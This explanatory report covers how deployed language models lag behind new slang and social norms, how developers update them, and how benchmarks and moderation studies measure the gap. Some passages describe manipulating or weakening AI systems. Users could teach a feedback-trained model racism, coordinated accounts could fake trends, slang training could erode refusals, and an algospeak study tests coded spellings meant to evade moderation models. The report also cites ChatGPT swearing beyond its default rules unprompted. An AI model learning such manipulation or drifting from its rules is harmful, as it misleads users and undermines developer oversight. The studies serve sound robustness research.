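# How deployed AI models can learn changing language and social norms from their users, and how this goes wrong

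## How language and norms change, and how a deployed model can learn of it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A developer trains a model on a very large body of text, then deploys it, which means making it available for other people to use. A deployed model may stay in service for months or years. During that time people invent words, give old words new meanings and change their minds about what is acceptable, while the model's knowledge of the language still dates from its training. Developers can update a model in several ways. The most direct is to let it learn from its own users, since they are the people changing the language and norms, but this also lets users, including dishonest ones, influence how the model behaves.

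Language changes partly through neologisms, which are new words or new senses of old words. "Rizz", a new word meaning charm, spread through online slang, and Oxford University Press named it word of the year for 2023. "Slop", once wet feed for pigs, now often means poor material churned out with AI. Social norms, the expectations a group shares about what people should or should not say or do, change too. American doctors and officials used "mental retardation" as a neutral diagnosis for decades, but by 2010, when Congress replaced it with "intellectual disability" in much of federal law, many people heard it as an insult.

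Each example causes a different problem for a model whose training data ends too early. The data may not contain "rizz". It will contain "slop" many times in older senses, so the model may not recognize that the meaning is new. The dictionary meaning of the diagnostic phrase has hardly changed, and a model could define it correctly while using it in a way that offends.

### Weights and the training cut-off

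What a model has learned in training sits in its weights, the numbers inside it that training sets and that determine its behaviour. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the model produces useful output, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from an online publication about AI. Grok 4.6, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in August 2026, belongs to a family of models with about 1.5 trillion weights. (xAI now also trades as SpaceXAI, and its developer documentation uses the name SpaceXSI.)

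A model's training data contains nothing from after its training cut-off date. In June 2026, the latest cut-offs among leading Western models were December 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026). Even these models' newest training data was therefore five or six months old. The same guide cites the maintainers of Qwen, a Chinese model family, who have said that a chatbot's answer about its own cut-off is unreliable because models are not trained to identify themselves.

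A single cut-off date can also mislead. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 gives a cut-off of January 2026 for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and June 2026 for a supplementary stage. The supplementary material included model-generated text on reasoning and technical concepts, engineering documents, and anonymized records of people working in Cursor, a coding assistant. Little of that is likely to contain new slang, so January is probably the better date for everyday language.

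A released model does not learn from a conversation unless someone trains it on that conversation. To produce a reply, a computer runs the user's text through the model's weights without changing them. Transformer points out that telling a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. If a user explains what "rizz" means, the model can use the word properly for the rest of the conversation because the explanation is still part of the text it is working from, but the next conversation starts without that explanation.

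For the lesson to last, someone has to save the exchange, select it and train on it. OpenAI lists information from users among the training data of GPT-5.6, and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) confirms that the company uses people's interactions with Grok, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. Each company still decides what to keep and when to train on it, which may be months later. Transformer considers this delay a safeguard, because bad actors could easily teach racism to a model that changed with every piece of feedback.

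### Four routes for new usage

**Context** is the text a model receives when it answers. It includes the user's message, the developer's standing instructions and any documents the software has retrieved, such as web search results. A search for "rizz" can supply a definition in seconds without changing the model's weights. xAI tells developers that Grok has no information about current events beyond its training data unless they turn on its search tools. Context can hold a lot of retrieved text. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in roughly two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels.

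**Stored memory** also works through context. The product saves notes from past conversations in a separate database and copies the relevant ones into the context of a later conversation. This lets the model use a family's private joke a month after learning it. Other users do not normally benefit from what one person has taught the model this way.

**Periodic retraining** puts new usage into the weights. The developer collects newer text, trains on it, tests the result and releases a new version. Transformer describes this as training again on everything the model had already learned plus the new material, which is slow and expensive. Developers also save time by training an existing model further. Grok 4.6 began as a checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, of Grok 4.5 and was released five weeks after it.

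**Online learning** means repeatedly updating a model's weights while it is in use, with data from that use. The same people then use the updated model, and the developer turns their use into the next round of training data. There is no sharp line between online learning and very frequent retraining. Google's Titans, a research design from December 2024, limits the changes to a small memory module that updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising input, while the core model stays frozen.

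The routes trade speed against permanence and ease of reversal, and one product can combine all four.

### How training changes the weights

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. For example, to teach Grok 4.20 which requests to refuse, xAI fine-tuned it on worked examples of reasoning about the company's refusal policy (*Grok 4.20 System Card*, 2026).

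In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes its own answers and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward signal. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to raise the average of r(x, y), the reward for answer y to prompt x. Scores can come from people, automatic checks or another model. For example, xAI uses a second language model to rate how bad an undesirable behaviour is, and lowers the reward accordingly.

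**Preference tuning** makes a model more likely to give answers people approve of and less likely to give answers they disapprove of. The data usually consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled with which one a person preferred, but it can also be thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Some methods adjust the model's weights directly from this data. Others first train a separate model to predict what people will approve of, and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

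An **adapter** is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen model and can later remove or replace. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a large grid of weights, W, stays fixed. Training sets the values in two thin grids, B and A, and the computer adds their product to W, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With an inner width of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can make small amendments but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

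**Catastrophic forgetting** is the loss of earlier skills or behaviour when a developer trains a model on new material. It happens because the same weights support many abilities, so changing them to improve one can damage another. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large models, though mixing old material in with the new reduces it. A model can lose manners and refusals as well as facts, so training it on current slang could in principle weaken its safety training.

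### Two meanings of "drift"

Language drift happens when people's usage moves away from the text a model was trained on. It continues even if the model's weights never change. Model drift happens when a deployed model's behaviour moves away from that of the version its developer tested. A model that is never updated falls further behind the language, but any update meant to close that gap can cause model drift by changing its behaviour in ways the tests did not cover.

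A model can drift while its name stays the same. OpenAI warns in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that it is "continually iterating on our models", so its latest scores for existing models may differ slightly from those it published earlier. A safety score therefore applies only to the snapshot that was tested. With xAI's models, developers can use a name with a date in it to get a specific release that will not change. A plain model name leads to the latest stable version, and a name ending in "latest" leads to the newest one. A business using either of these two can find that its product behaves differently even though it hasn't changed its own software.

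### What products do in late 2026

Most of what companies publish still describes models that change at releases. OpenAI also updates models between numbered versions. In August 2026, it issued a new safety document for updates to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. These updates are more frequent than new generations of models, but they are still documented releases, unlike a system whose weights change with each day's conversations.

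European rules should make the difference visible. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The form for it, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), includes the latest date of data collection and whether training continues on new data after that date. Compliance is uneven. AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 did not state whether the model was continuously trained. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that trains a model further should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a significant change to it, so a model that changed every week could go through about 26 versions between summaries.

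Cursor and Grok 4.20 stand out for claims that they are updated much faster. Cursor's makers have described a cycle of about five hours from use to updated model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk's company has since acquired Cursor.

### The weekly cycle of Grok 4.20

xAI opened Grok 4.20 to the public as a beta, or trial version, on 17 February 2026. Musk made the announcement on X, the social network he owns, and asked people to send feedback. What set the model apart from earlier ones was supposed to be a "rapid learning" architecture that would keep improving it now that the public was using it, though the company did not fully disclose what had changed inside, as The News' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* (2026) noted. The improvements were to come weekly. On 18 March Musk confirmed that this was still the rhythm, according to BASENOR's *Grok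 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post from a shop for Tesla accessories that follows his companies closely.

The first named update, Beta 2, arrived on 3 March, two weeks after the launch. AIgazine's summary of the official release notes lists better instruction-following, fewer false claims by the model about its own abilities, cleaner typesetting of scientific text, more reliable image search and fewer errors with multiple images. No item concerns vocabulary or norms. Engineers could also make all of these repairs by ordinary fine-tuning, and some might need only new instructions or a change to the surrounding software, so they are weak evidence of online learning from users. For the next beta, Grok 4.3, Musk promised release notes as each fix shipped, and BASENOR's *Grok 4.3 Beta Is Live* said Grok had previously been something of a black box between updates.

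xAI's most detailed account of Grok 4.20, the system card of 7 April, does not mention weekly learning. It describes a conventional sequence of pretraining, a further stage to improve particular knowledge and skills, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on human and synthetic reward signals. xAI trained the model's refusals on a mixture of synthetic data and "production" data, which comes from live use. xAI does not say how soon the production data reached the weights, who selected it, or whether user ratings counted as reward. The test results are for "the final deployed checkpoint" unless the card states otherwise, while outside evaluators worked with an early snapshot. If the weights were changing every week, those results covered only one version in a series.

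Information about the current models is similarly incomplete. In its summary for Grok 4.5 as updated by Grok 4.6, filed under the European rules on 12 August 2026, SpaceXAI gave June 2026 as the latest date of data collection and said the model is "continuously refined on new data after this date". It did not explain how often, by what method, or whether the new data comes from conversations. The statement cannot apply to the dated versions, which the company promises developers it will not update. It could refer to the consumer app or to work on the next release.

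Developers appear to get new models through ordinary versioned releases. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026) list Grok 4.20 on 10 March, Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September, with no weekly model updates in between. Grok 4.7's training cut-off was May 2026, about four months before its release. These notes do not rule out faster changes in the app, because they cover the service for developers, while the February promise concerned a beta for the general public.

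Musk's timetables are an uncertain guide here. Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported that in late June he said models "completely trained from scratch" would follow every month for the rest of the year. But Grok 4.6 was Grok 4.5 with further training. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that on 10 November, seven weeks after the release of Grok 4.7, Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning.

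## Measuring how far a model has fallen behind current usage

A developer deciding whether to update a model needs to know how far it has fallen behind current usage. The training cut-off date does not show how much usage has changed since then, or how well the model handles words that were not in its training data. Researchers measure the gap by testing models on text written after their training or on lists of new words, but they need a different method for old words with new meanings.

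### The time-split test

Developers often test a language model on text picked at random from the same collection as its training data. The test text then comes from the same years as the training text, so a good score is weak evidence that the model will handle next year's language. In a time-split test, researchers instead train a model on text from before a chosen date and test it on text from after.

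Later text may also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to change, such as longer articles. A careful test therefore compares the model with a control model trained on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period. The difference between their scores measures how much worse the first model predicts because it is out of date.

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, ran this test at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained models with 287 million weights on news articles and scientific abstracts up to September 2017, then tested them on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. They scored the models by perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came:

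PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of words and p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to word i given the words before it. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 20 means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

On one news collection, the control model scored 21.11 and the out-of-date model scored 22.45, which is 6 per cent worse. The gap was 8 per cent for scientific abstracts and 16 per cent for a larger news collection, and it widened as the test text got newer. Making the model bigger did not solve the problem. A smaller model trained on recent data could beat a model 60 per cent larger that lacked that data.

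### What an average hides

A 6 per cent rise in perplexity can reflect a serious failure on new words, because perplexity is an average over all words, and most words in any text are old. Suppose one word in a hundred is new slang, and an out-of-date model gives it a thousandth of the probability that a current model would. The other 99 words are unaffected. The average inside the formula rises by ln(1,000)/100, or about 0.069, which multiplies perplexity by e^0.069, or about 1.07, a rise of only 7 per cent.

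Lazaridou and colleagues saw the same effect when they looked only at new words. They chose 287 words that appeared at least 50 times in the test articles and were either missing from the training data or at least five times rarer there. These words made up less than 1 per cent of the test text. The out-of-date model's perplexity on them was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. Part of that difference would remain in an up-to-date model, because rare names are always hard to predict.

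The model predicted these words much better when an earlier use was still in its context. Perplexity was about 695 the first time one of them appeared in an article. The second time, it was about 76 if the first use was still in context and about 2,700 if it had dropped out. The model could copy a new word from nearby text without having learned it.

### Tweets and newspaper comments

News articles adopt slang late, so social media should give an earlier signal. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 90 million tweets from before 2020, then continued its training every three months with 4.2 million new ones. They tested each version on 300,000 tweets from every quarter of 2020 and 2021. Because the models predict hidden words from the text on both sides, the team measured pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity calculated by hiding one word at a time.

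The model from the first quarter of 2020 scored 4.52 on tweets from its own quarter and 5.14 on tweets from the last quarter of 2021, which is 13.68 per cent worse. Scores generally worsened by almost 10 per cent in a year. Each quarterly update improved the score on that quarter's tweets by 2 to 4 per cent. The model updated with tweets from the last quarter of 2021 scored 4.46 on tweets from that quarter, so those tweets were not harder in themselves.

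A model's prediction score can worsen without its work getting worse. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) measured how older training data affects a practical task, spotting comments that a newspaper's moderators would reject. The study used 256,173 reader comments from November 2018 to June 2020, supplied by one of Germany's largest newspapers, whose moderators had rejected about 6.5 per cent of them. It scored detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged comments that moderators had rejected with the share of rejected comments that the detector flagged. A detector trained only on earlier comments scored 0.590 on the last eight months, while one whose training data included comments from those months scored 0.632. The gap grew from about 0.04 in November 2019 to 0.10 in June 2020.

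They also divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a detector on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when detectors were tested on later comments, but fell little or not at all on earlier ones. They attribute this difference to news events, which people keep mentioning afterwards but could not have mentioned beforehand. This suggests that recent training text is more useful for classifying old comments than old text is for classifying recent ones.

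These losses are probably larger than a modern language model's would be. The detectors used counts of 3,000 common words and word pairs, so they ignored any word not on that list. The period also included the start of the Covid pandemic. "Corona" appeared 3,019 times in March and April 2020, and most of the other frequent new words were also about the virus.

Justen and colleagues separate two kinds of change that could make a detector fail. In the first, the comments change, for example because of new slang, but the standard for judging them stays the same. The distribution of comments, p(X), shifts, while p(y | X), the probability of verdict y for a given comment, does not. In the second, p(y | X) itself changes, for example because editors become stricter or a new social norm takes hold. The Covid vocabulary suggests the first kind of change here, but the experiment could not measure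 the two separately.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 large language models on the same problem, asking them whether English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 were hateful. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on the 2017 posts to 0.60 on those from 2022. Its training data ran to October 2023, so its training cut-off cannot explain the fall. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, when the word has become a political insult.

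Much of this drop probably occurred because hateful posts made up a smaller share of the later sample. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labelled every post harmless, its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about half in 2017 to about 30 per cent in 2022. When hateful posts are rarer, a larger share of the posts a detector flags are harmless, so its F1 score for hateful posts drops even if its error rates stay the same. The F1 score of a detector with GPT-4o's 2017 error rates would have fallen from 0.76 to about 0.63 for this reason alone.

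Their second experiment avoids the problem. They used 341 pairs of sentences that differed in one word, which was a neologism in one sentence and an older word that fitted the same place in the other. Both sentences in a pair should have received the same verdict, but GPT-4o gave different verdicts in 9.4 per cent of pairs, and 6 of the 20 models did so in more than 10 per cent. The usual hate-speech benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, did not predict which models would perform best on the dated posts. The correlations between the rankings were slightly negative, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

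### Tests built around new words

Tests of individual new words avoid the averaging problem. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) introduced an early example, NEO-BENCH, built from 2,505 English words and phrases that spread around 2020 to 2023. The researchers first asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation services to translate 100 sentences containing new words into Chinese. The systems got 34 to 47 per cent right. When the researchers replaced each new word with a common one that fitted the sentence, the systems got 67 to 73 per cent right. The rest of each sentence stayed the same, so the new words caused the drop.

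The full benchmark also has models choose a missing word and write definitions, and it compares the perplexity of new words with that of common ones. Four older models, including T5 and GPT-J, averaged 32 per cent on the missing words and 12 per cent on definitions. One model defined "angel shot", a code that a customer can use to tell a bartender they feel unsafe, as a cocktail of whiskey and cream.

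Zheng and colleagues also showed that perplexity can be misleading. Old words with new senses had the lowest perplexity of all the neologisms, but models did worst at defining and translating them. For example, a model easily predicts the familiar word "ice", but explains its common meaning even when it refers to a petrol or diesel car taking up an electric charging space.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *KoNeoBench*, published in September, tested nine models on Korean, in which speakers often cut words up and join the pieces. "Hokangseu", a holiday spent in a hotel, combines "hotel" with the French "vacance". The benchmark contains 1,785 words that had appeared in online news since 2020 and that lexicographers had checked. GPT-5.4 did best on every task:

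| Task in KoNeoBench | GPT-5.4 | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the missing new word | 66% | 47% |
| Recover the source words of a blend or abbreviation (F1, out of 100) | 50 | 27 |
| Find the word from a different subject category | 67% | 42% |
| Find the word from a different specialist field | 84% | 55% |
| Write a definition from the word alone (out of 10) | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Write a definition with an example sentence (out of 10) | 8.7 | 7.2 |

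Linguistics students beat GPT-5.4 at choosing the missing word and recovering source words, but GPT-5.4 was better at recognizing specialist fields. Google's Gemini graded the definitions and gave slightly higher scores than a human lexicographer did.

Lee and colleagues point out that most of the models came out after most of the words had appeared, so the cut-off could not fully explain the low scores. A new word may be in the training data but too rare for the model to learn it. A month later, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested this more directly in *KoAGE*. They collected 4,271 Korean neologisms from chat messages, video comments and online communities as well as newspapers, and dated each one's first known use. The dates let them score 21 models separately on words from before and after each model's cut-off. The table gives the percentage of words that some of these models defined correctly.

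| Model | Training cut-off | Word alone: before / after cut-off | With one example sentence: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 22.1 / 7.1 | 45.2 / 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 51.2 / 21.2 | 70.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 64.9 / 25.8 | 71.9 / 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 40.8 / 11.2 | 62.2 / 41.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 57.5 / 19.5 | 70.0 / 41.5 |

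The figures for later words are not strictly comparable between models, because each model was tested on a different set of them. Only 237 of the 4,271 words date from 2025 or 2026, so the newest models' results are based on few examples.

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at five models and found that each could define only 13 to 30 per cent of the words from the year of its cut-off. A model's knowledge of new words therefore starts to decline before its cut-off. This is probably because people keep writing about a word for years after it appears, and a model trained soon after the word's first use has seen little of that text. Web search narrowed the gap but did not close it.

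Across the 13 commercial models, one example sentence raised the share of post-cut-off words defined correctly from 11 to 31 per cent. When the models only had to choose which of four words fitted a gap, they were right 83 per cent of the time. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look nearly up to date when it still cannot explain most of the new words.

### Coded spellings and slang in moderation

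Some new usage is algospeak, in which writers alter words to get past moderation software while keeping them understandable to human readers. Older filters relied on fixed lists of banned words. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) explains that as new slurs appear and meanings shift, these lists miss new abuse and flag harmless posts. A language model might do better if it can work out what an altered word stands for.

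*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) tested this with seven models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Grok. The researchers wrote 20 false sentences about Covid and altered each using seven techniques, such as respelling, emoji and code words. They applied each technique to five different degrees, which gave 700 test sentences. Each model had to judge whether a sentence contained misinformation and, in a separate test, recover the original words.

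The results depended on whether the altered word still resembled the original. GPT-4o-mini, the model described in most detail, recovered most respelled words and still flagged more than 80 per cent of the sentences with the heaviest unfamiliar respelling. Code words were much harder. It recovered the original in only 40 per cent of sentences with a single code word, and it failed to flag most sentences when code words replaced more of the important terms.

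GPT-4o-mini often kept flagging sentences after it stopped recognizing the code word, presumably because the other words revealed the subject. A moderation score is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the slang. The test was also artificial, because the researchers made up the alterations themselves and showed the models single sentences without the surrounding conversation that would help a community member understand a code word. They did not test human readers, so they cannot tell which sentences people would have understood.

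### Detecting a change of meaning

Researchers look for new senses of a word by checking whether the words around it have changed. If "slop" once appeared near "pigs" and "bucket" and now appears near "AI" and "images", its meaning has probably changed. A list of new spellings would miss this because "slop" is an old word.

In *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content*, a Google study, Amba Hombaiah, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how the words used with country hashtags changed between 2014 and 2017. For each hashtag, they listed the 1,000 words that most often appeared with it in each of the two years. To calculate the shift, they divided the number of words in both lists by the number in either, and subtracted the result from 1. The shift for #usa was 65.59 per cent, which means that 512 of the 1,000 words from 2014, just over half, were still on the list in 2017.

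In 2014, #usa often appeared with words about the football World Cup, and in 2017 with political slogans such as "#maga". Its neighbours changed because people were discussing different events, but the hashtag still meant the United States.

The researchers chose tweets for further training using related signals from the model itself. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which depends partly on the words around it. One method compared embeddings before and after a round of training, and favoured tweets containing the words whose embeddings had changed most. Another favoured tweets in which the model was bad at predicting words from their neighbours. A developer can measure these prediction errors while the model is in use and start an update when they rise.

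One test of the methods was to have models predict which of 16 country hashtags belonged to a tweet from 2014. A model trained on 2013 tweets scored an F1 of 0.124. Further training on a random sample of 2014 tweets raised this to 0.583, and choosing tweets by how much embeddings had moved raised it to 0.628. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on new text, regardless of how it was chosen. The task also partly measures knowledge of the news, because information about who is playing in the World Cup can help a model match a tweet to a country. Topics matter less in recognizing offensive tweets from 2019, and on that task careful selection brought no statistically significant gain over random sampling.

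Later methods are meant to track meaning more closely. *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026) tracks semantic frames, the types of situation in which a word is used. For example, the word "plane" moved from geometry to travel. In the study's tests, this simpler method outperformed many based on neighbouring words or embeddings. Slang is still difficult. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026) found that systems for telling slang senses from standard ones had high overall accuracy largely because they classified the common senses correctly. Even the best systems misclassified a substantial share of the rare slang senses.

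### How measurements mislead

As the #usa result shows, a test of changing language can mostly pick up changing news. When Lazaridou and colleagues broke down their results, performance fell fastest on names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Their new words included "Novichok", the nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, and "Ardern", after New Zealand's new prime minister. A model that lacks these names needs new facts, which a search can supply, and may have no trouble with current slang. Sentence pairs that differ in one word, like those in NEO-BENCH, are better at separating changes in language from changes in the news. A word that is becoming more common may even be one that people have picked up from AI models.

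Dictionaries and other reference works record words late, which causes errors in tests that use them to date words. Zheng and colleagues found fewer than half of their neologisms in Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can add slang. In the KoAGE collection, 31 per cent of the words were missing from the reference works consulted. For words of obscure origin, searching for actual uses changed the dates taken from reference works by 4.5 years on average. If a test dates a word too late, it can treat a word from the model's training data as newer than the training cut-off, which makes the model look better at handling new language. KoNeoBench has a related weakness, because its words come from news articles and its editors excluded expressions used only within particular groups. Both Korean benchmarks also omit old words with new meanings, because nobody can date them reliably.

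The model's cut-off is uncertain too. Grok 4.6 has two cut-off dates, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models often have several partial cut-offs. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that a model's effective cut-off can differ from the one its developer reports because even a recent web collection contains many old pages.

A test with accurate dates may still represent only some speakers' language. NEO-BENCH draws mainly on American and British English. *Far Out* (2026) tested slang from Australia and India. One older model, RoBERTa-large, gave the exact expected answer for 5 of 1,238 Australian items and 6 of 243 Indian ones. Exact matching is a harsh standard because several words may fit, and current chatbots would probably do better. But a good average score for English could still hide poor results for many of its speakers.

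The same applies to communities within a country. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) asked models to define queer slang, and all scored below the human benchmark. They did worst when they saw only the term, with no sign that it was slang, and improved when given an example sentence or a note about the kind of language involved. Models may therefore get some terms wrong because they choose the majority's meaning, even when they know the slang one.

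Members of a group may reclaim a slur and use it with pride, but an outsider can still use the same word as an attack. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared automatic moderation systems with the judgement of the communities concerned. None of the systems matched that judgement reliably, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Some of the systems take their policy as written instructions. Adding explicit definitions to those instructions changed the reasons the systems gave more than the decisions they made.

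## Deciding which changes a model should follow

A developer that finds a gap between its model and current usage does not have to close all of it. The model can understand a new usage, use it in its own answers, or accept the norm behind it and judge what other people say and do by that norm. Understanding is nearly always worth having, because a model that misreads a word cannot respond sensibly to the person who wrote it. There should be a separate reason for using the new language and for accepting the norm.

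### Five changes

A model should understand a new slang term such as "rizz" and occasionally use it. It might need the word when helping a teenager write a birthday message, but the word would sound odd in an answer about tax. There is hardly any social norm about using the word for the model to accept, since nobody minds if someone says "charm" instead.

Reclaimed slurs are harder. "Queer" was a common insult for much of the twentieth century, and many gay, bisexual and transgender people now use it for themselves. A model has to understand both uses, or it will flag friendly posts and miss hostile ones. It can use "queer" in established terms such as "queer studies", or for someone who describes themselves that way. Other reclaimed slurs are still acceptable only from members of the group. A model should accept that norm and not flag members' posts for using these words, but it should not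 use them itself, because it is not a member.

In deciding whether to adopt a new form of address, a model should give the most weight to whether people use it. Someone who gives their title as "Mx", a gender-neutral alternative to "Mr" and "Ms", has asked other people to call them that. A model can use the title without taking a side in wider arguments about gender, just as a person can call a priest "Father" without sharing his religion. The model has no reason to correct users who prefer the older titles.

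A model should understand a newly popular insult without adopting it. A moderation system that takes "gammon", a British political insult, to mean ham will miss the abuse. The word's popularity is no reason for a model to call anyone a gammon, although it might use the word in a character's dialogue if a user asks for satire.

What people consider rude also changes. Many younger people read a full stop at the end of a short text message as cold or annoyed. A model drafting a text to one of them should probably leave the full stop out, and could warn the user how it may come across. But the model should not conclude that a grandfather who texts "OK." is being rude, because he may not share the norm.

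A product can start using language it was only meant to understand without anyone clearly deciding that it should. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* (August 2026) describes a casual chat in which ChatGPT used the f-word about an anime character, although the editor chatting with it had gone no further than "God damn". The article suggests this happened because OpenAI's written rules discourage swearing only by default, and the tone of a conversation can override that. The editor liked the change but expected that others would not, and he could not tell whether OpenAI had intended it.

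### The case for following norms

A model that never changes is not neutral, because it keeps applying the standards of its training date and misjudges groups whose usage has changed since then. A chatbot trained on text from 2000 and still in use today would offer "mental retardation" as the polite term for intellectual disability. These errors mostly harm those groups. In the moderation tests described earlier, the systems did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

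Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that the preferences people express when they rate a model's answers contain the moral blind spots of their time. A model trained on those preferences and used by millions of people may reinforce these blind spots and make them harder to correct, which the researchers call value lock-in. Their example of the progress it could prevent is the abolition of slavery. A chatbot trained to please people in a slave-owning society would have learned to defend slavery.

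Opponents can answer that the everyday harms are mostly failures of understanding, since a model can learn, without adopting anyone's values, that friends use a word affectionately. This is a good answer for many wrongly flagged posts, but not all. Deciding whether a post is abusive requires a standard of abuse, and keeping the standard from the training date is as much a choice as adopting today's.

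### The case against

A view is not right just because most people hold it or because they adopted it recently. Norms can get worse, as they did in Germany in the 1930s, when open contempt for Jews became far more acceptable within a few years. A model that learned its norms from users there would have learned to accept that contempt.

A trend can also be temporary, so a model may learn it just as people are dropping it. A small group can fake a trend with coordinated accounts, and a developer may struggle to tell it from a real shift. Qiu and colleagues want models to change with the times, but they don't think following current opinion is enough. They point out that a model that does this still tends to reinforce the status quo.

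The best reply is that this argument is much stronger for morals than for manners. If nearly everyone in a group takes a gesture as an insult, then making that gesture to them is insulting. Common expectations largely determine what is polite, but they don't determine who deserves rights. Many real changes involve both manners and morals. Replacing "mental retardation" changed a label, but it also expressed a view about the respect owed to disabled people, and on that question the opinions of the people described are better evidence than majority opinion. To avoid following temporary trends, a developer can wait to see whether a change lasts, but it will then be late to adopt the changes that do.

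### Can a model pick up unwritten norms?

Few groups write their norms down, so a model has to infer many of them from how people react. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (November 2026), Liu, Reichart and Korhonen tested whether small models can do this. They built a simulated environment of 1,264 social scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. Google's Gemini wrote the scenarios based on norms from existing collections.

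In each scenario, a "learner" model has a social goal and talks to a character from the relevant culture, played by a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. The character must not explain the norms, and grants the goal only if the learner observes them. After at most four turns, the larger model gives the learner a social reputation score of 1 if it observed every norm on a checklist, 0 if it observed only some, and −1 if it violated any. The average score is the share of fully correct conversations minus the share that contained a violation.

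The researchers tried four arrangements on six learners with roughly two to eight billion weights each. The first was the plain model. The second added a prompt that made the model reason about the situation and its norms at every turn. The third kept a memory of what the character seemed to believe and want, updated at every turn. The fourth had a "reflective" memory: after each conversation, the learner reviewed the whole transcript and its score, then wrote general rules, such as presenting business cards with both hands. The software added relevant rules to the learner's context in later conversations, and the learner's weights never changed. Each learner went through 50 scenarios per culture three times. The table gives average scores across the five cultures, with the memory results taken from the second and third rounds.

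| Learner | Plain model | Reasoning prompt | Memory updated every turn | Reflective memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Reflective memory did best with every learner and beat the plain model by a statistically significant margin each time. Updating the memory at every turn made both Llama models worse, and the researchers think this was probably because it amplified noise in single remarks. Even with reflective memory, only the two Gemma models scored clearly above zero, and they may have had an advantage because a related Google model wrote the scenarios.

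Part of the gain came from repetition. The learners saw the same scenarios in every round, and the memory always retrieved notes from the current scenario first. Reflective memory raised Gemma 4 E4B's score by 0.21 on repeated scenarios and 0.12 on new ones, and Qwen3 8B's by 0.18 and 0.06. Most of the improvement appeared by the second round. When Gemma 4 E4B continued for five rounds, its score rose from 0.21 to 0.35.

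Liu and colleagues repeated these English conversations with the same two learners in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic, but kept the instructions and judging in English. Reflective memory raised Gemma's average from 0.12 to 0.33 and Qwen's from −0.15 to −0.06.

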